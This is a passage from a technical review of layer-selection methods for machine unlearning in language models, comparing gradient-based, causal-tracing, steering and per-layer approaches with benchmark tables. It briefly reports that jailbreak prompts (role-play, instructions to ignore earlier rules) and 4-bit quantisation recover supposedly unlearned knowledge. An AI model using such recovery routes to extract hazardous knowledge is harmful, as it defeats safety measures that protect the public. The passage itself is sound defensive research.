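All of this holds only for small edits to the original model. Unlearning usually takes many steps, and after the first hundred the gradients may rank the layers differently. The bound also compares edits of equal length, which real training doesn't produce. FOM-UL, the method in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, uses AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a layer with small gradients moves about as far per step as one with large gradients.

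The bound also doesn't show which layers store the information. For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs $w_2 w_1 x$, with $x = 1$, $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. The output is 1, and setting either weight to zero makes it zero, so both are equally necessary. But the derivative of the output is 0.1 with respect to $w_1$ and 10 with respect to $w_2$, because the large $w_1$ multiplies any change in $w_2$. Likewise, an early transformer layer that only encodes the subject of a question can have a large gradient even though later layers store the answer.

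### SURE and the problem of rounding

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, turned to gradient norms because quantisation can bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Companies often quantise a model, rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits, to save memory. Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO with added terms to protect the retain set. The unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge, but had 83% of it after 4-bit rounding.

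Their explanation is that unlearning barely moves the weights. Common benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while the rates for ordinary training of large language models peak at 0.0001 or more. If the largest weight in a block is 200, the available 4-bit values are 25 apart, so if unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 9, both values round to 0 and the edit disappears. The 8-bit values are about 1.6 apart, so the same edit survives.

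A larger learning rate would push more weights into a new rounding interval, but would also do more damage. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose SURE, which uses a large learning rate but updates only a few parts of the model. SURE computes the gradient norm of the forget loss for each module, such as an attention head or a feed-forward part, and trains only the modules whose norm is above the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile. The retain set is used in the training loss but not to choose the modules.

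On the Harry Potter books, SURE made unlearning much more resistant to 4-bit rounding, but the model also lost some of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Adding SURE to NPO with ordinary training on the retain set cut the rounded model's score for verbatim recall of the books from 66.0 to 0. Its score on questions about the books fell less, from 31.9 to 24.4, and its score on retained knowledge fell from 53.2 to 43.2. With a Kullback–Leibler penalty in place of retain-set training, verbatim recall fell from 70.9 to 16.1, but the score on questions about the books rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9. These comparisons change the learning rate and the set of trained modules together, so we can't tell from them how much the gradient norm contributed. Zhang and colleagues also warn that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

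### Adding the direction of the gradient

SURE's rule cannot tell whether an edit that removes the forget set will also damage the retain set. Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, use the angle between the two gradients for this. Their method, SLUG, gives each layer two scores:

$$\mathrm{Importance}(l) = \frac{\|g_f\|_2}{\|\theta^{(l)}\|_2}, \qquad \mathrm{Alignment}(l) = \cos(g_f, g_r)$$

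Here $g_r$ is the layer's retain gradient. SLUG looks for layers with high importance and low alignment. Usually no single layer has both the highest importance and the lowest alignment, so SLUG keeps the layers that no other layer beats on both (the Pareto front). It then edits a single layer, in one step along a gradient computed once. It chooses the step length by direct testing, trying ten values and checking the results on a small validation set.

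Cai and colleagues used SLUG to remove celebrities from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They also compared ways of choosing what to edit on five celebrities, using a single step each time. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. The first column is how often the removed person's name is among the model's top five guesses, so lower is better there.

| Choice of layer | Removed person | ImageNet objects | Celebrity faces |
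|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.2 | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Importance only | 0.0 | 21.0 | 42.0 |
| Alignment only | 5.6 | 31.1 | 54.2 |
| Random layer | 6.9 | 33.4 | 52.9 |
| Importance and alignment (SLUG) | 0.0 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| All layers | 0.0 | 59.7 | 53.7 |

Choosing a layer by importance alone made the model forget the person completely, but it did more damage than choosing a random layer on both other tests, even though Cai and colleagues describe the random choice as the worst overall. This result counts against ranking layers by the forget gradient alone. The combination works much better, which fits the argument above about angles. Editing every layer preserved object recognition almost as well as SLUG did, so the benefit of editing one well-chosen layer appears only on faces, the material closest to what the model had to forget.

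Cai and colleagues also tested SLUG on image generators and on models that answer questions about images. In both cases, SLUG edits a CLIP encoder. They did not test it on text-only language models.

### Multiplying gradients by weights

In the two-weight example, the derivatives were 0.1 and 10 although both weights mattered equally. Multiplying each derivative by its weight fixes this, because both products are 1. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, published in July, use this product as a score:

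$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -\theta_i \, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}$$

WAG measures how relative changes in the weights affect the loss. If each weight $\theta_i$ changes by a small fraction $\epsilon_i$ of its value, the loss changes by $-\sum_i \epsilon_i \mathrm{WAG}_i$ to first order.

*WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a precedent for this idea in unlearning. It scores each weight by how the forget loss would change if that weight were rescaled and the model's weights then readjusted to keep the retain loss at its minimum. Without the readjustment, the score reduces to the same product of weight and gradient. *WAGLE* includes the readjustment because an edit is of little use if restoring the model's other abilities would undo the forgetting.

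Datta and colleagues show that their score finds fragile weights. When they set about 1,500 of the three billion weights in Llama-3.2-3B to zero, accuracy fell to nearly zero on most of their tests of coding, mathematics and common sense. Zeroing equally small sets of weights chosen by size or by gradient did less damage. Setting a weight to zero is a relative change of 100%, so the test suits their score. But unlearning by gradient descent makes absolute changes, and the plain gradient is a more natural measure for those.

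Layers can be scored by counting their most sensitive weights or by averaging over all their weights, and the two methods can favor opposite ends of the network. In Gemma-3-12B, the most sensitive weights are mostly in the last layers, while average scores tend to be higher in early and middle layers. Datta and colleagues used counts to choose layers for unlearning. On TOFU, they compared GradDiff applied to the 75% of layers with the highest counts with GradDiff applied to the whole model.

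The experiments tested three versions of the score, which use the lowest values, the highest values and the largest absolute values. All three improved the truth ratio, which measures how far the model has stopped preferring true answers to false ones. With absolute values, it rose from 0.50 to 0.59 on Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.29 to 0.36 on Gemma-3-12B. General usefulness stayed about the same on Llama and rose from 0.53 to 0.59 on Gemma, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.04. The comparison doesn't include a random 75% of layers, or the 75% with the largest gradient norms. Any two selections of this size share at least half of the model's layers, so perhaps leaving out almost any quarter would have helped.

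### The ratio in work on quantisation

In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (September 2026), Wang, Deng and colleagues use the ratio $\mathrm{Sig}(l)$ to protect retained knowledge during unlearning. They compute each layer's forget and retain gradient norms on small samples, train the layers with the highest ratios and freeze the rest. The method also rounds selected weights during training so that the unlearning survives later rounding.

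Wang and colleagues compared their method with SURE on a benchmark of BBC news articles, after 4-bit rounding. They tested four combinations of gradient ascent or NPO with a term for the retain set, and in all four their method kept more of the retained knowledge, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. It also produced at least as much forgetting as SURE, as measured by questions about the forgotten articles, but SURE was somewhat better at preventing verbatim recall in three of the four combinations. SURE ignores retain gradients, so one would expect this pattern if the denominator of the ratio protects useful layers. The rounding during training might also explain part of it.

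### FOM-UL

FOM-UL, which its designers are presenting at AACL-IJCNLP 2026, is the fullest test of the ratio as a rule for choosing layers in language models. It works as follows:

1. Take a small batch from each set and compute $I(l)$, $I_r(l)$ and $\mathrm{Sig}(l)$ for every layer of the original model.
2. Keep the layers whose ratio exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If there are more than $k$ of them, keep the top $k$.
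3. Train only these layers, with a combination of three losses.
4. Measure how much the model still remembers. If it is too much, add the layer with the next highest ratio and train again.

The first of the three losses is gradient ascent on the forget set and the second is ordinary training on the retain set. The third, the mismatch loss, pushes the model's predictions on forget prompts away from those of the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For layer $l$, one step is

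$$\theta^{(l)} \leftarrow \theta^{(l)} + \eta_F \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} + \eta_M \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mismatch}} - \eta_R \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

where the $\eta$ are separate learning rates.

FOM-UL keeps the ranking fixed for stability, even after training has changed the gradients. The FOM-UL paper also proves that adding a layer can't reduce the best forgetting that a single small step can achieve, since a larger set of layers still allows every edit that the smaller one did. The proof doesn't show that the next layer in the ranking is the best one to add.

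The table gives their TOFU results for Llama-3.2-1B, a small 16-layer model, on a scale from 0 to 10. Residual memorisation is the overlap between the model's continuations and the forgotten text. The privacy gap measures how differently the model treats forgotten examples compared with a model that never saw them, and should be close to zero.

| Method | Residual memorisation | Privacy gap | Retained knowledge |
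|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 5.80 | 8.80 | 2.90 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 4.24 | 4.88 | 2.07 |
| SURE + gradient ascent | 2.08 | 4.24 | 1.98 |
| FOM-UL + gradient ascent | 2.96 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| NPO with retain training | 2.06 | 6.94 | 2.36 |
| SURE + NPO | 1.60 | 3.40 | 1.96 |
| FOM-UL + NPO | 1.58 | 2.66 | 2.34 |
| LUNAR | 1.28 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| FOM-UL, all three losses | 1.24 | 1.96 | 2.90 |

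With plain gradient ascent, SURE forgets more (2.08 against 2.96), but FOM-UL keeps more retained knowledge (2.42 against 1.98). The evidence for the ratio is stronger with NPO, where FOM-UL forgets as much as SURE and keeps more. The full method has the best scores in the table, but it also adds the mismatch loss, so its lead over SURE and LUNAR isn't due to the choice of layers alone.

A second experiment keeps the losses fixed and changes only the layers, which makes it the most relevant one here:

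| Layers edited | Number | Residual memorisation | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio | 1 | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Highest ratios | 2 | 1.90 | 2.89 |
| Highest ratios | 4 | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Highest ratios | 8 | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| Early, middle and late layers mixed | 12 | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| Layers 1 to 4 only | 4 | 4.80 | 2.05 |
| FOM-UL's automatic choice | not given | 1.24 | 2.90 |

Editing four layers with high ratios works much better on both measures than editing the first four layers. Editing twelve layers instead of eight adds almost no forgetting and slightly reduces retained knowledge. But the high-ratio layers are mostly in the middle and later parts of the network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of depth. Editing four late layers chosen without computing gradients might have worked as well. The right comparison would have been four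 middle or late layers with low ratios.

The FOM-UL paper also tests whether forgetting survives rounding the weights. Residual memorisation for the full method rises from 1.24 to 2.04 at 8 bits and 2.44 at 4 bits. SURE with NPO goes from 1.60 to 2.06 and 2.42, so its score rises less and it forgets about as well as FOM-UL after rounding. LUNAR, which was close to FOM-UL at full precision, reaches 3.88 at 4 bits. FOM-UL still scores better than SURE with NPO on retained knowledge at 4 bits, 2.04 against 1.80, though much of its original advantage is gone.

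FOM-UL's designers argue that it resists rounding because it makes larger changes in fewer places. They report that 5.6% of the updated weights moved at least half a 4-bit rounding step, compared with 2.8% for SURE and 0.7% for gradient ascent on the whole model. They also give the median change as 1.18 times half a step, which would mean that at least half of the weights moved more than half a step. The 5.6% figure and the median therefore can't describe the same set of weights.

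Another test wrapped the questions in jailbreak prompts, such as role-play and instructions to ignore earlier rules. These prompts recovered the forgotten answer 11.6% of the time from FOM-UL, 16.5% from SURE with NPO, 19.8% from LUNAR and 21.4% from MemFlex, another method that uses gradients to choose what to edit.

Some of the paper's numbers are probably errors. The unedited Llama-3.2-1B has the same four scores and standard deviations on TOFU, BBC news, the Harry Potter books and KnowUnDo, a benchmark of private and copyrighted material. Most of the unlearning methods also have identical scores on the news articles and the books. Such different texts are unlikely to produce identical results. The main results may still be correct, but they need independent replication before anyone relies on small differences between methods. The main tests also don't include WMDP, so they don't directly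 test the unlearning of hazardous knowledge.

### Large layers, well-learned answers and cancelling gradients

The simplest of the three standard complaints about gradient norms is that larger layers have larger norms. If the typical entry stays the same, a vector with four times as many entries is twice as long. This matters little for whole transformer layers, which normally all have the same number of weights, and it cancels out in $\mathrm{Sig}(l)$, but it matters for SURE, whose modules differ in size. Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of weights gives the typical gradient per weight. Dividing by the number itself would overcorrect and favour small modules.

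SLUG divides the gradient norm by the norm of the weights, which also grows with the square root of their number. This removes the effect of layer size but makes the score depend on how large the individual weights are. It makes matters worse in the two-weight example, where the scores become 0.01 and 100 and the gap grows from a hundredfold to ten-thousandfold. If an edit may change a layer by at most 1% of its weight norm, the largest first-order change in loss is $0.01\,\|\theta^{(l)}\|_2\, I(l)$, so the gradient norm should be multiplied by the weight norm rather than divided by it.

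A more worrying complaint is that gradients are smallest for the answers a model knows best. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct token and $z$ the raw score that the model converts into this probability. For the usual loss,

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

The factor $1 - p$ is 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. By the chain rule, it carries over to the gradient of every weight in the model. Other things being equal, a well-learned answer therefore has a gradient norm fifty times smaller than an uncertain one. Suppose 90 tokens of a forget text have $p = 0.99$ and 10 have $p = 0.5$. The first group contributes 0.9 and the second contributes 5, so the well-learned tokens, presumably the ones most in need of unlearning, supply only 15% of the total.

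For a single token, however, the factor shrinks every layer's gradient equally, so the ranking stays the same. Saturation distorts the ranking only when the ranking combines tokens that favour different layers, because the tokens the model is less certain about dominate. Rescaling each token's norms to sum to 1 across layers gives every token equal influence. Another remedy is to differentiate the gap between the correct token's score and that of the highest-scoring alternative, because this gap doesn't flatten out as $p$ approaches 1.

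The last complaint is that gradients from different examples can cancel. Suppose layer 4 has gradients of $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$ on two forget texts, while layer 9 has $(1, 0)$ on both. The average gradient has length 0 at layer 4 and 1 at layer 9, so layer 9 is chosen. Averaging the lengths instead gives 3 and 1, so layer 4 is chosen. Wang and colleagues average the norms over small batches, which avoids cancellation between batches but not within them. Another option is to average the squared gradients of single examples, which estimates the Fisher information. Cai and colleagues cite this quantity as the inspiration for SLUG's importance score, but the score uses the norm of an averaged gradient, so examples can still cancel.

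Averaging the norms also changes what the score means. The average reflects how strongly each text depends on the layer, but there may be no single edit that can exploit that dependence. If all the texts share one small edit, their gradients do cancel, because any small change to layer 4 that raises the loss on one text lowers it on the other.

For the ratio, cancellation can be worse than a source of noise. In the textbook setting, the forget and retain sets together make up the training data. If training has reached a minimum, the total gradient is zero in every layer. With $n_f$ forget examples and $n_r$ retain examples,

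$$n_f\, g_f + n_r\, g_r = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\|g_f\|_2}{\|g_r\|_2} = \frac{n_r}{n_f}$$

This holds for each layer separately, so every layer would have the same ratio, which would be 9 for a forget set of 10%, for example. Computed ratios will still differ, because real training stops short of a minimum and a small batch doesn't reproduce the full average. But these two effects could explain more of the differences than the layers themselves do. Averaging the gradient norms of single examples avoids the problem, because individual gradients need not be zero at a minimum even when their sum is.

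## The case for choosing layers by testing them

Activation scores and gradient norms describe the model before editing, so ranking layers by them assumes that they predict what an edit will do. The alternative is to intervene on a layer and measure the outcome. People who favour this approach object that the scores are only correlational. This objection applies more to activations than to gradients, because a gradient measures the effect of a real change to the weights, though a vanishingly small one.

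Researchers can test a layer by removing what it adds, restoring its activations in a run they have corrupted, shifting its activations in a chosen direction, or doing the unlearning at that layer.

### Removing and restoring

Removal is the simplest of these to run.

1. Run questions from the forget set and the retain set through the unchanged model and record the accuracy on each.
2. Run them again with layer $l$ switched off, so that the residual stream passes it unchanged: $h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)}$. To test the MLP alone, keep the attention part and drop only the MLP's output.
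3. Note how far each accuracy falls.
4. Switch the layer back on and repeat with the next one.

The retain questions matter as much as the forget questions. Suppose that removing layer 1 lowers both WMDP and MMLU to 25%, while removing layer 14 lowers WMDP from 64% to 50% and MMLU from 58% to 57%. Layer 1 has the larger effect on the hazardous answers, but only because removing it reduces the model to guessing on both tests, so layer 14 is the better candidate. Part of any drop also comes from giving later layers input unlike what they received in training. Replacing the layer's contribution with its average over many texts, instead of deleting it, reduces this mismatch.

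Causal tracing works in the opposite direction. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in", which a model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, give the model the prompt, save its activations and record the probability of the right answer.
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's words at the input, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. Record the new probability.
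3. In the restored run, keep the noise but overwrite one activation, at one layer and one token, with its saved clean value. Record how much of the probability comes back.
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and token.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, average the recovery over $B$ prompts of $T$ tokens and call it the causal effect:

$$\mathrm{CE}(l) = \frac{1}{B\,T}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big(P^{\,\mathrm{restored}}_{b,i,l} - P^{\,\mathrm{corrupted}}_{b}\Big)$$

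If noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5, the effect of that activation is 0.4.

Removal shows whether the model needs a layer, and tracing shows whether restoring the layer's clean output is enough to recover the answer. The two tests can give different results. Suppose layers 10 and 12 can each supply a fact without the other. Only tracing finds them, because removing either one changes nothing but restoring either one recovers the answer. If the answer needs both layers, only removal finds them, because removing either one destroys the answer and restoring just one doesn't recover it.

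Kim and colleagues point out that tracing is also limited because the model in the restored run already has the fact in its weights, so later layers may supply it. A restored activation that only identifies the subject as the Space Needle could bring back "Seattle" without containing anything about Seattle. Their transplant experiment avoids this problem because the receiving model had never been trained on the facts being tested.

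### Two methods that rely on tracing

KUDA is an unlearning method that uses tracing to decide which MLPs to edit. Fang and colleagues trace attention and the MLP separately rather than scoring whole layers, because both write to the residual stream and a layer's high score could come from either. In the model they plot, MLPs have larger effects than attention in roughly layers 3 to 9, and attention has larger effects in layers 14 to 20.

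Editing layers 3 to 6, which had the highest MLP effects, removed little of the targeted knowledge and severely damaged the rest. Editing layers 10 to 12, which can also have high effects, damaged the model too. Layers 4 to 9 worked well, with only small differences between selections within that range. Fang and colleagues suggest that the earliest layers handle general features of language and that layers 10 to 12 are at a transition between retrieving knowledge and combining it with context. These explanations are plausible, but they don't follow from the tracing scores.

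KUDA deals with this by adding a rule about position. It sorts the ten layers with the highest MLP effects by depth, starts from the middle of the list and moves deeper until it finds four neighbouring layers, at least three of them in the top ten. This gives layers 6 to 9, which overlap with layers 5 to 7, the ones Li and colleagues edited in RMU after a plain search. Fang and colleagues arrived at the position rule by looking at unlearning results, so KUDA's choice depends a good deal on direct trials as well as on tracing.

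Tracing also doesn't make the choice specific to the forget set. Fang and colleagues traced 1,000 general factual statements, questions about the Harry Potter books and questions about BBC news, and found similar patterns each time. They use this to justify tracing each model once and reusing the result. But if the pattern is the same for every topic, it shows where the model handles facts in general. It can't identify a layer where virology is easier to separate from other biology, which is what a forget-to-retain ratio is meant to find.

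Fang and colleagues have better evidence for separating MLPs from attention. They ran KUDA with its usual edits to the MLPs' down-projections, then again while also editing part of the attention weights in the same layers.

| Model | Weights edited | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 63.8 | 58.1 |
| | MLP | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| | MLP and attention | 41.4 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 59.6 | 63.3 |
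| | MLP | 29.2 | 60.6 |
| | MLP and attention | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 74.2 | 73.0 |
| | MLP | 28.4 | 68.9 |
| | MLP and attention | 27.5 | 45.8 |

Editing attention as well as the MLPs lowered MMLU by 9 to 24 points and did not clearly improve forgetting. The comparison keeps the other settings fixed, which isolates the change but may favour the MLP-only version, because Fang and colleagues had tuned those settings for it.

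Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used tracing for their entry in an unlearning competition. The organisers had trained two sizes of OLMo, an open language model, on invented documents and personal details. Entrants had to remove some of these and keep others. Agrawal and Huang traced 125 questions about details such as a named person's social security number, adding noise only to the name. Restoring the stream in the first six layers (0 to 5) brought back the right answers, so they trained those layers and froze the rest. They used a version of gradient difference that gives the retain set more weight whenever the loss on that set rises.

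Early layers are likely to do well in this test wherever the model stores the facts, because the noise enters at the name, and restoring the whole stream there before the noise spreads undoes the corruption. If the name is a single token, restoring the stream at the bottom of the model would reproduce the clean run exactly. KUDA has less of this problem because it restores only the output of one part of a layer and leaves the noise in the stream.

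Agrawal and Huang also compared training different parts of the 7-billion-weight model, using eight passes over the public data. The task score below combines forgetting and retention on the competition's own material.

| Trained part | Task score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.587 | 0.391 |
| Layers 0–5, attention and MLP | 0.775 | 0.410 |
| Layers 0–5, attention only | 0.378 | 0.472 |
| Layers 0–5, MLP only | 0.572 | 0.477 |

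Training six layers worked better than training all of them. Training attention as well again increased the damage, although here it also improved the task score. The table doesn't include any other group of six layers, so it is better evidence for editing fewer layers than for editing the ones that tracing picked.

In the competition itself, the 7B entry reached a task score of 0.964, but its MMLU score fell from 0.509 to 0.275, a loss of 46% that left it close to guessing. Agrawal and Huang suspect overfitting, since the organisers' final dataset was about twice the size of the public one. The much smaller losses in the table, from the same six layers, make that believable. Choosing a few early layers evidently doesn't limit the damage if training goes on for too long. (The smaller model also lost some of its MMLU score, but it started at about 0.27 and so had almost nothing to lose.)

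### Steering at each layer

Steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves its weights alone. At the layer under test, the researcher adds a chosen direction $d$ to the stream,

$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \alpha\, d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. The model then answers the forget and retain questions, and the researcher repeats this at the next layer with a direction computed for that layer. A good layer is one where the push removes the unwanted answers and leaves the others as they were.

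Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such a sweep in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* because earlier work with sparse autoencoders had picked a layer, such as layer 7, without much evidence. They tested layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 of the 26 layers in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. At each one they selected the 10, 50 or 100 features most associated with cybersecurity texts, steered along them and measured accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Accuracy dropped most when they steered at layer 3, and the drop shrank with depth.

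The selection used only the drop in WMDP score, which could reflect either forgetting or general damage. A push at layer 3 passes through 23 more layers, while one at layer 23 passes through only three. The residual stream also has a smaller norm in early layers, so a push of fixed length changes it by a larger fraction. Both effects would favour layer 3 even if cybersecurity knowledge were spread evenly through the network. Running MMLU alongside WMDP at each of the six layers would have helped a lot in distinguishing forgetting from general damage.

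Wang and colleagues then built an unlearning method, SSPU, on the features from layer 3. It resembles RMU but takes its target from directions unrelated to the forget set and discourages weight changes outside the directions related to that set. They report that it improved forgetting on WMDP cybersecurity by 3.22% over RMU. All the methods they compared edited the same weights, the MLP up-projections of layers 1 to 3, so this gain is not evidence for or against the choice of layer.

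LUNAR judges a layer by what the model writes when someone steers it there. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, want an unlearned model to state that it can't answer, and to do so in a sentence that fits the question. They compute the direction by subtracting the mean activation on the forget set from the mean activation on prompts that the model already declines, such as questions about countries that don't exist. For each candidate layer they add this direction on forget prompts, let the model respond and turn the response into a vector that represents its meaning. The layer's score is

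$$s_1 - s_2$$

where $s_1$ is the response's cosine similarity to a suitable reply, such as an apology for not having the information, and $s_2$ is its similarity to the wrong kind of refusal, such as one that calls the question dangerous. Earlier work had searched responses for phrases like "I'm sorry" or used the probability that the response begins with "I". Shen and colleagues found that raising the latter could produce gibberish made of repeated "I"s.

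This criterion suits LUNAR's purpose, but it would be a poor general guide for choosing layers. A layer scores well if steering its activations produces a graceful refusal, even if the layer has no connection to the knowledge being unlearned. The score also leaves out the retain set, which is used only later, in the training loss.

### Unlearning at each layer in turn

The most direct test is to run the unlearning method at one layer or group of layers, measure forgetting and retained knowledge, then restore the original weights and repeat with the next. Li and colleagues chose RMU's read layer this way, and Fang and colleagues compared layer groups in a smaller test of the same kind.

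TULIP, a method from September 2026, picks a layer for each input. Its forget loss makes the stream at that layer perpendicular to the direction that raises the unwanted token's score. Kim and colleagues ran a full sweep over layers, applying this loss at one fixed layer at a time for the whole forget set. They used Llama-3.1-8B and the middle-sized forget set of TOFU. Retained knowledge hardly changed with depth. Forgetting was best near the second-to-last layer, but still worse than when the layer was picked separately for each input.

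That result does not necessarily conflict with KUDA's layers 6 to 9 or SSPU's layer 3, because a layer's rank depends on the intervention planned there. KUDA edits four layers, whereas a TULIP loss at layer 31 can change every layer from 1 to 31. TULIP also works at the final token, where the answer appears, while tracing with noise on a name mostly tests how the model processes that name.

Kim and colleagues' main method applies the loss at the boundary after which the remaining layers only turn a finished answer into output. They estimate this boundary with the logit lens, because a transplant needs a second model that never saw the forget set. When they checked the estimates against transplants, the logit lens separated layers before the boundary from later ones more accurately than two trained alternatives did. Moving the loss a few layers above or below the estimated boundary made forgetting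 worse.

They then added the per-input choice to four existing methods, keeping each method's objective. Forget quality in this table is the p-value from a test of whether the unlearned model differs from one trained without the forget set. A value near zero means the two are easy to tell apart. Retained knowledge is the overlap with correct answers, and the model trained without the forget set scores 0.943 on this measure.

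| Method | Retained knowledge, original | With per-input layers | Forget quality, original | With per-input layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.0000000036 | 0.00012 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |

SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison. For the first three methods, the gains in retained knowledge are large and well above the variation between repeated runs of the original methods. The gains in forgetting are less certain, because each figure comes from one run on one forget set. NPO's forget quality had a standard deviation of 0.17 over three ordinary runs, so a rise of 0.15 could be chance. GradDiff's forget quality improved by a factor of more than 30,000, but the model it produces is still easy to tell apart from one that never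 saw the data.

For GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, moving the loss from the output to an intermediate layer leaves the layers above it unchanged, which could protect retained knowledge even if every input used the same layer. RMU is a better test of choosing a layer for each input because it already worked at a single intermediate layer. With RMU, choosing per input improved forgetting but slightly reduced retained knowledge.

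If the boundary varies this much, a single ranking averages over inputs that need the loss at different layers. Suppose the model finishes computing the answer by layer 12 for half the forget tokens and by layer 24 for the other half. A loss at layer 12 is too early for the second half, because later layers can still produce the answer. A loss at layer 24 is too late for the first half, because it can also change twelve layers that only pass the answer on. An average could rank layer 18 highest, even though it is too late for the first half and too early for the second.

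This argument applies most clearly to methods that target a known answer. RMU disrupts the residual stream early, before the model has computed any answer, and KUDA's similar patterns across datasets suggest that this stage occurs at similar depths for many facts. A single ranking of layers may therefore be good enough for RMU. The per-input rule is also hard to apply to ordinary documents, because it depends on finding the layer from which the target token stays the top prediction. No such layer exists for a word that the model would not have predicted, and research papers contain many such words.

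TULIP nevertheless did well on WMDP. With retain texts close in subject to the forget texts, it lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.7% to 37.0%, compared with 45.2% for RMU, and kept a slightly higher MMLU score (52.8% against 51.2%). On cybersecurity, it lowered the score to 26.7% with almost no loss on MMLU. TULIP's own loss function contributes to these results, so they can't be credited to the choice of layers alone.

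### Cost, tuning and lasting edits

Tracing takes a long time, which is the usual complaint about direct tests. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model needs 1,280 restored runs if MLPs and attention are tested separately. Tracing Zephyr-7B took Fang and colleagues 2 hours and 10 minutes. KUDA's remaining steps took about 18 minutes with the single pass over the data that they used for WMDP. They could have run those steps on about seven different groups of layers in the time tracing took, not counting evaluation. Tracing is worth the time only if the result serves many forget sets, which is why they reuse it.

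Steering takes less compute. According to Shen and colleagues, testing a layer takes one forward pass, or about $2N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ weights, compared with $6N$ for ordinary training of all the weights. Testing all 32 layers of a model would then take about as much compute as eleven training passes over the same tokens. Removal takes about the same compute per layer. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are 35,960 ways to choose four layers out of 32, but only 29 of these are groups of four neighbours. Fang and colleagues found a slight advantage for neighbouring layers, so testing only those groups may sacrifice little.

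Tuning on the test set is a subtler danger. Wang and colleagues chose layer 3 by its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, then reported SSPU's results on the same test. With 1,987 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. If six layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best of them would look about 1.3 points better than average by chance. The real bias is smaller because every layer was tested on the same questions, and the baselines edited the same layers, so the bias probably doesn't explain SSPU's lead. It would matter more in a search over dozens of layer groups. Choosing layers on one half of the questions and reporting results on the other would avoid the problem, and CRISP used such a split to tune its settings. Fang and colleagues provided a partial check of this kind for KUDA's position rule by applying it to several models and benchmarks.

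Unlearning is the only one of the four tests that leaves the weights changed. Steering can push every forget prompt in the chosen direction because the researcher decides when to apply it. Edited weights have to produce that push from the input alone, with no label marking which prompts are hazardous. A layer can therefore respond well to steering and still be a poor place for an edit, if the activations reaching it are too similar for hazardous and harmless texts. KUDA's layers 3 to 6 show a similar gap between tracing results and editing results, and researchers who edit single facts have reported it too.

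LUNAR narrows the gap by training the layer to imitate the intervention that selected it. Let $H_f$ and $H_r$ be the inputs to the layer's down-projection on the forget and retain sets. Let $A_f$ be its outputs on the forget set with the steering direction added, and $A_r$ its unchanged outputs on the retain set. The training problem is then to find the matrix

$$\widehat{W} = \arg\min_W \left\| \begin{bmatrix} H_f \\ H_r \end{bmatrix} W - \begin{bmatrix} A_f \\ A_r \end{bmatrix} \right\|_2$$

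Shen and colleagues show that, with a small added penalty, this fitting problem has a unique closed-form solution. The best fit can still be poor if forget and retain texts give the down-projection similar inputs. The remaining error would be a useful score for a layer, because it measures how well the weights can reproduce the successful intervention.

Unlearning at each layer in turn avoids the gap, but a fair comparison needs suitable settings for every layer, such as RMU's target length. Tuning each layer separately provides these settings, but it multiplies the number of runs and gives every layer more chances to score well by luck on the questions used for tuning.

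## The case that finding the stored knowledge does not tell you where to edit

Causal tracing and most layer scores assume that the layer holding a fact is the layer to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on model editing, where the aim is to replace a fact with a chosen false one. They found that causal tracing gave almost no help in choosing the layer.

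Hase and colleagues mainly studied ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to the down-projection of a single MLP. ROME's designers chose which layer to edit from tracing results averaged over many facts. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, this made layer 6 the default. Hase and colleagues instead traced 652 facts that GPT-J already got right, one at a time, and many seemed to be stored well away from layer 6, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If where a fact is stored determines where an edit works, ROME at layer 6 should do worse on those facts.

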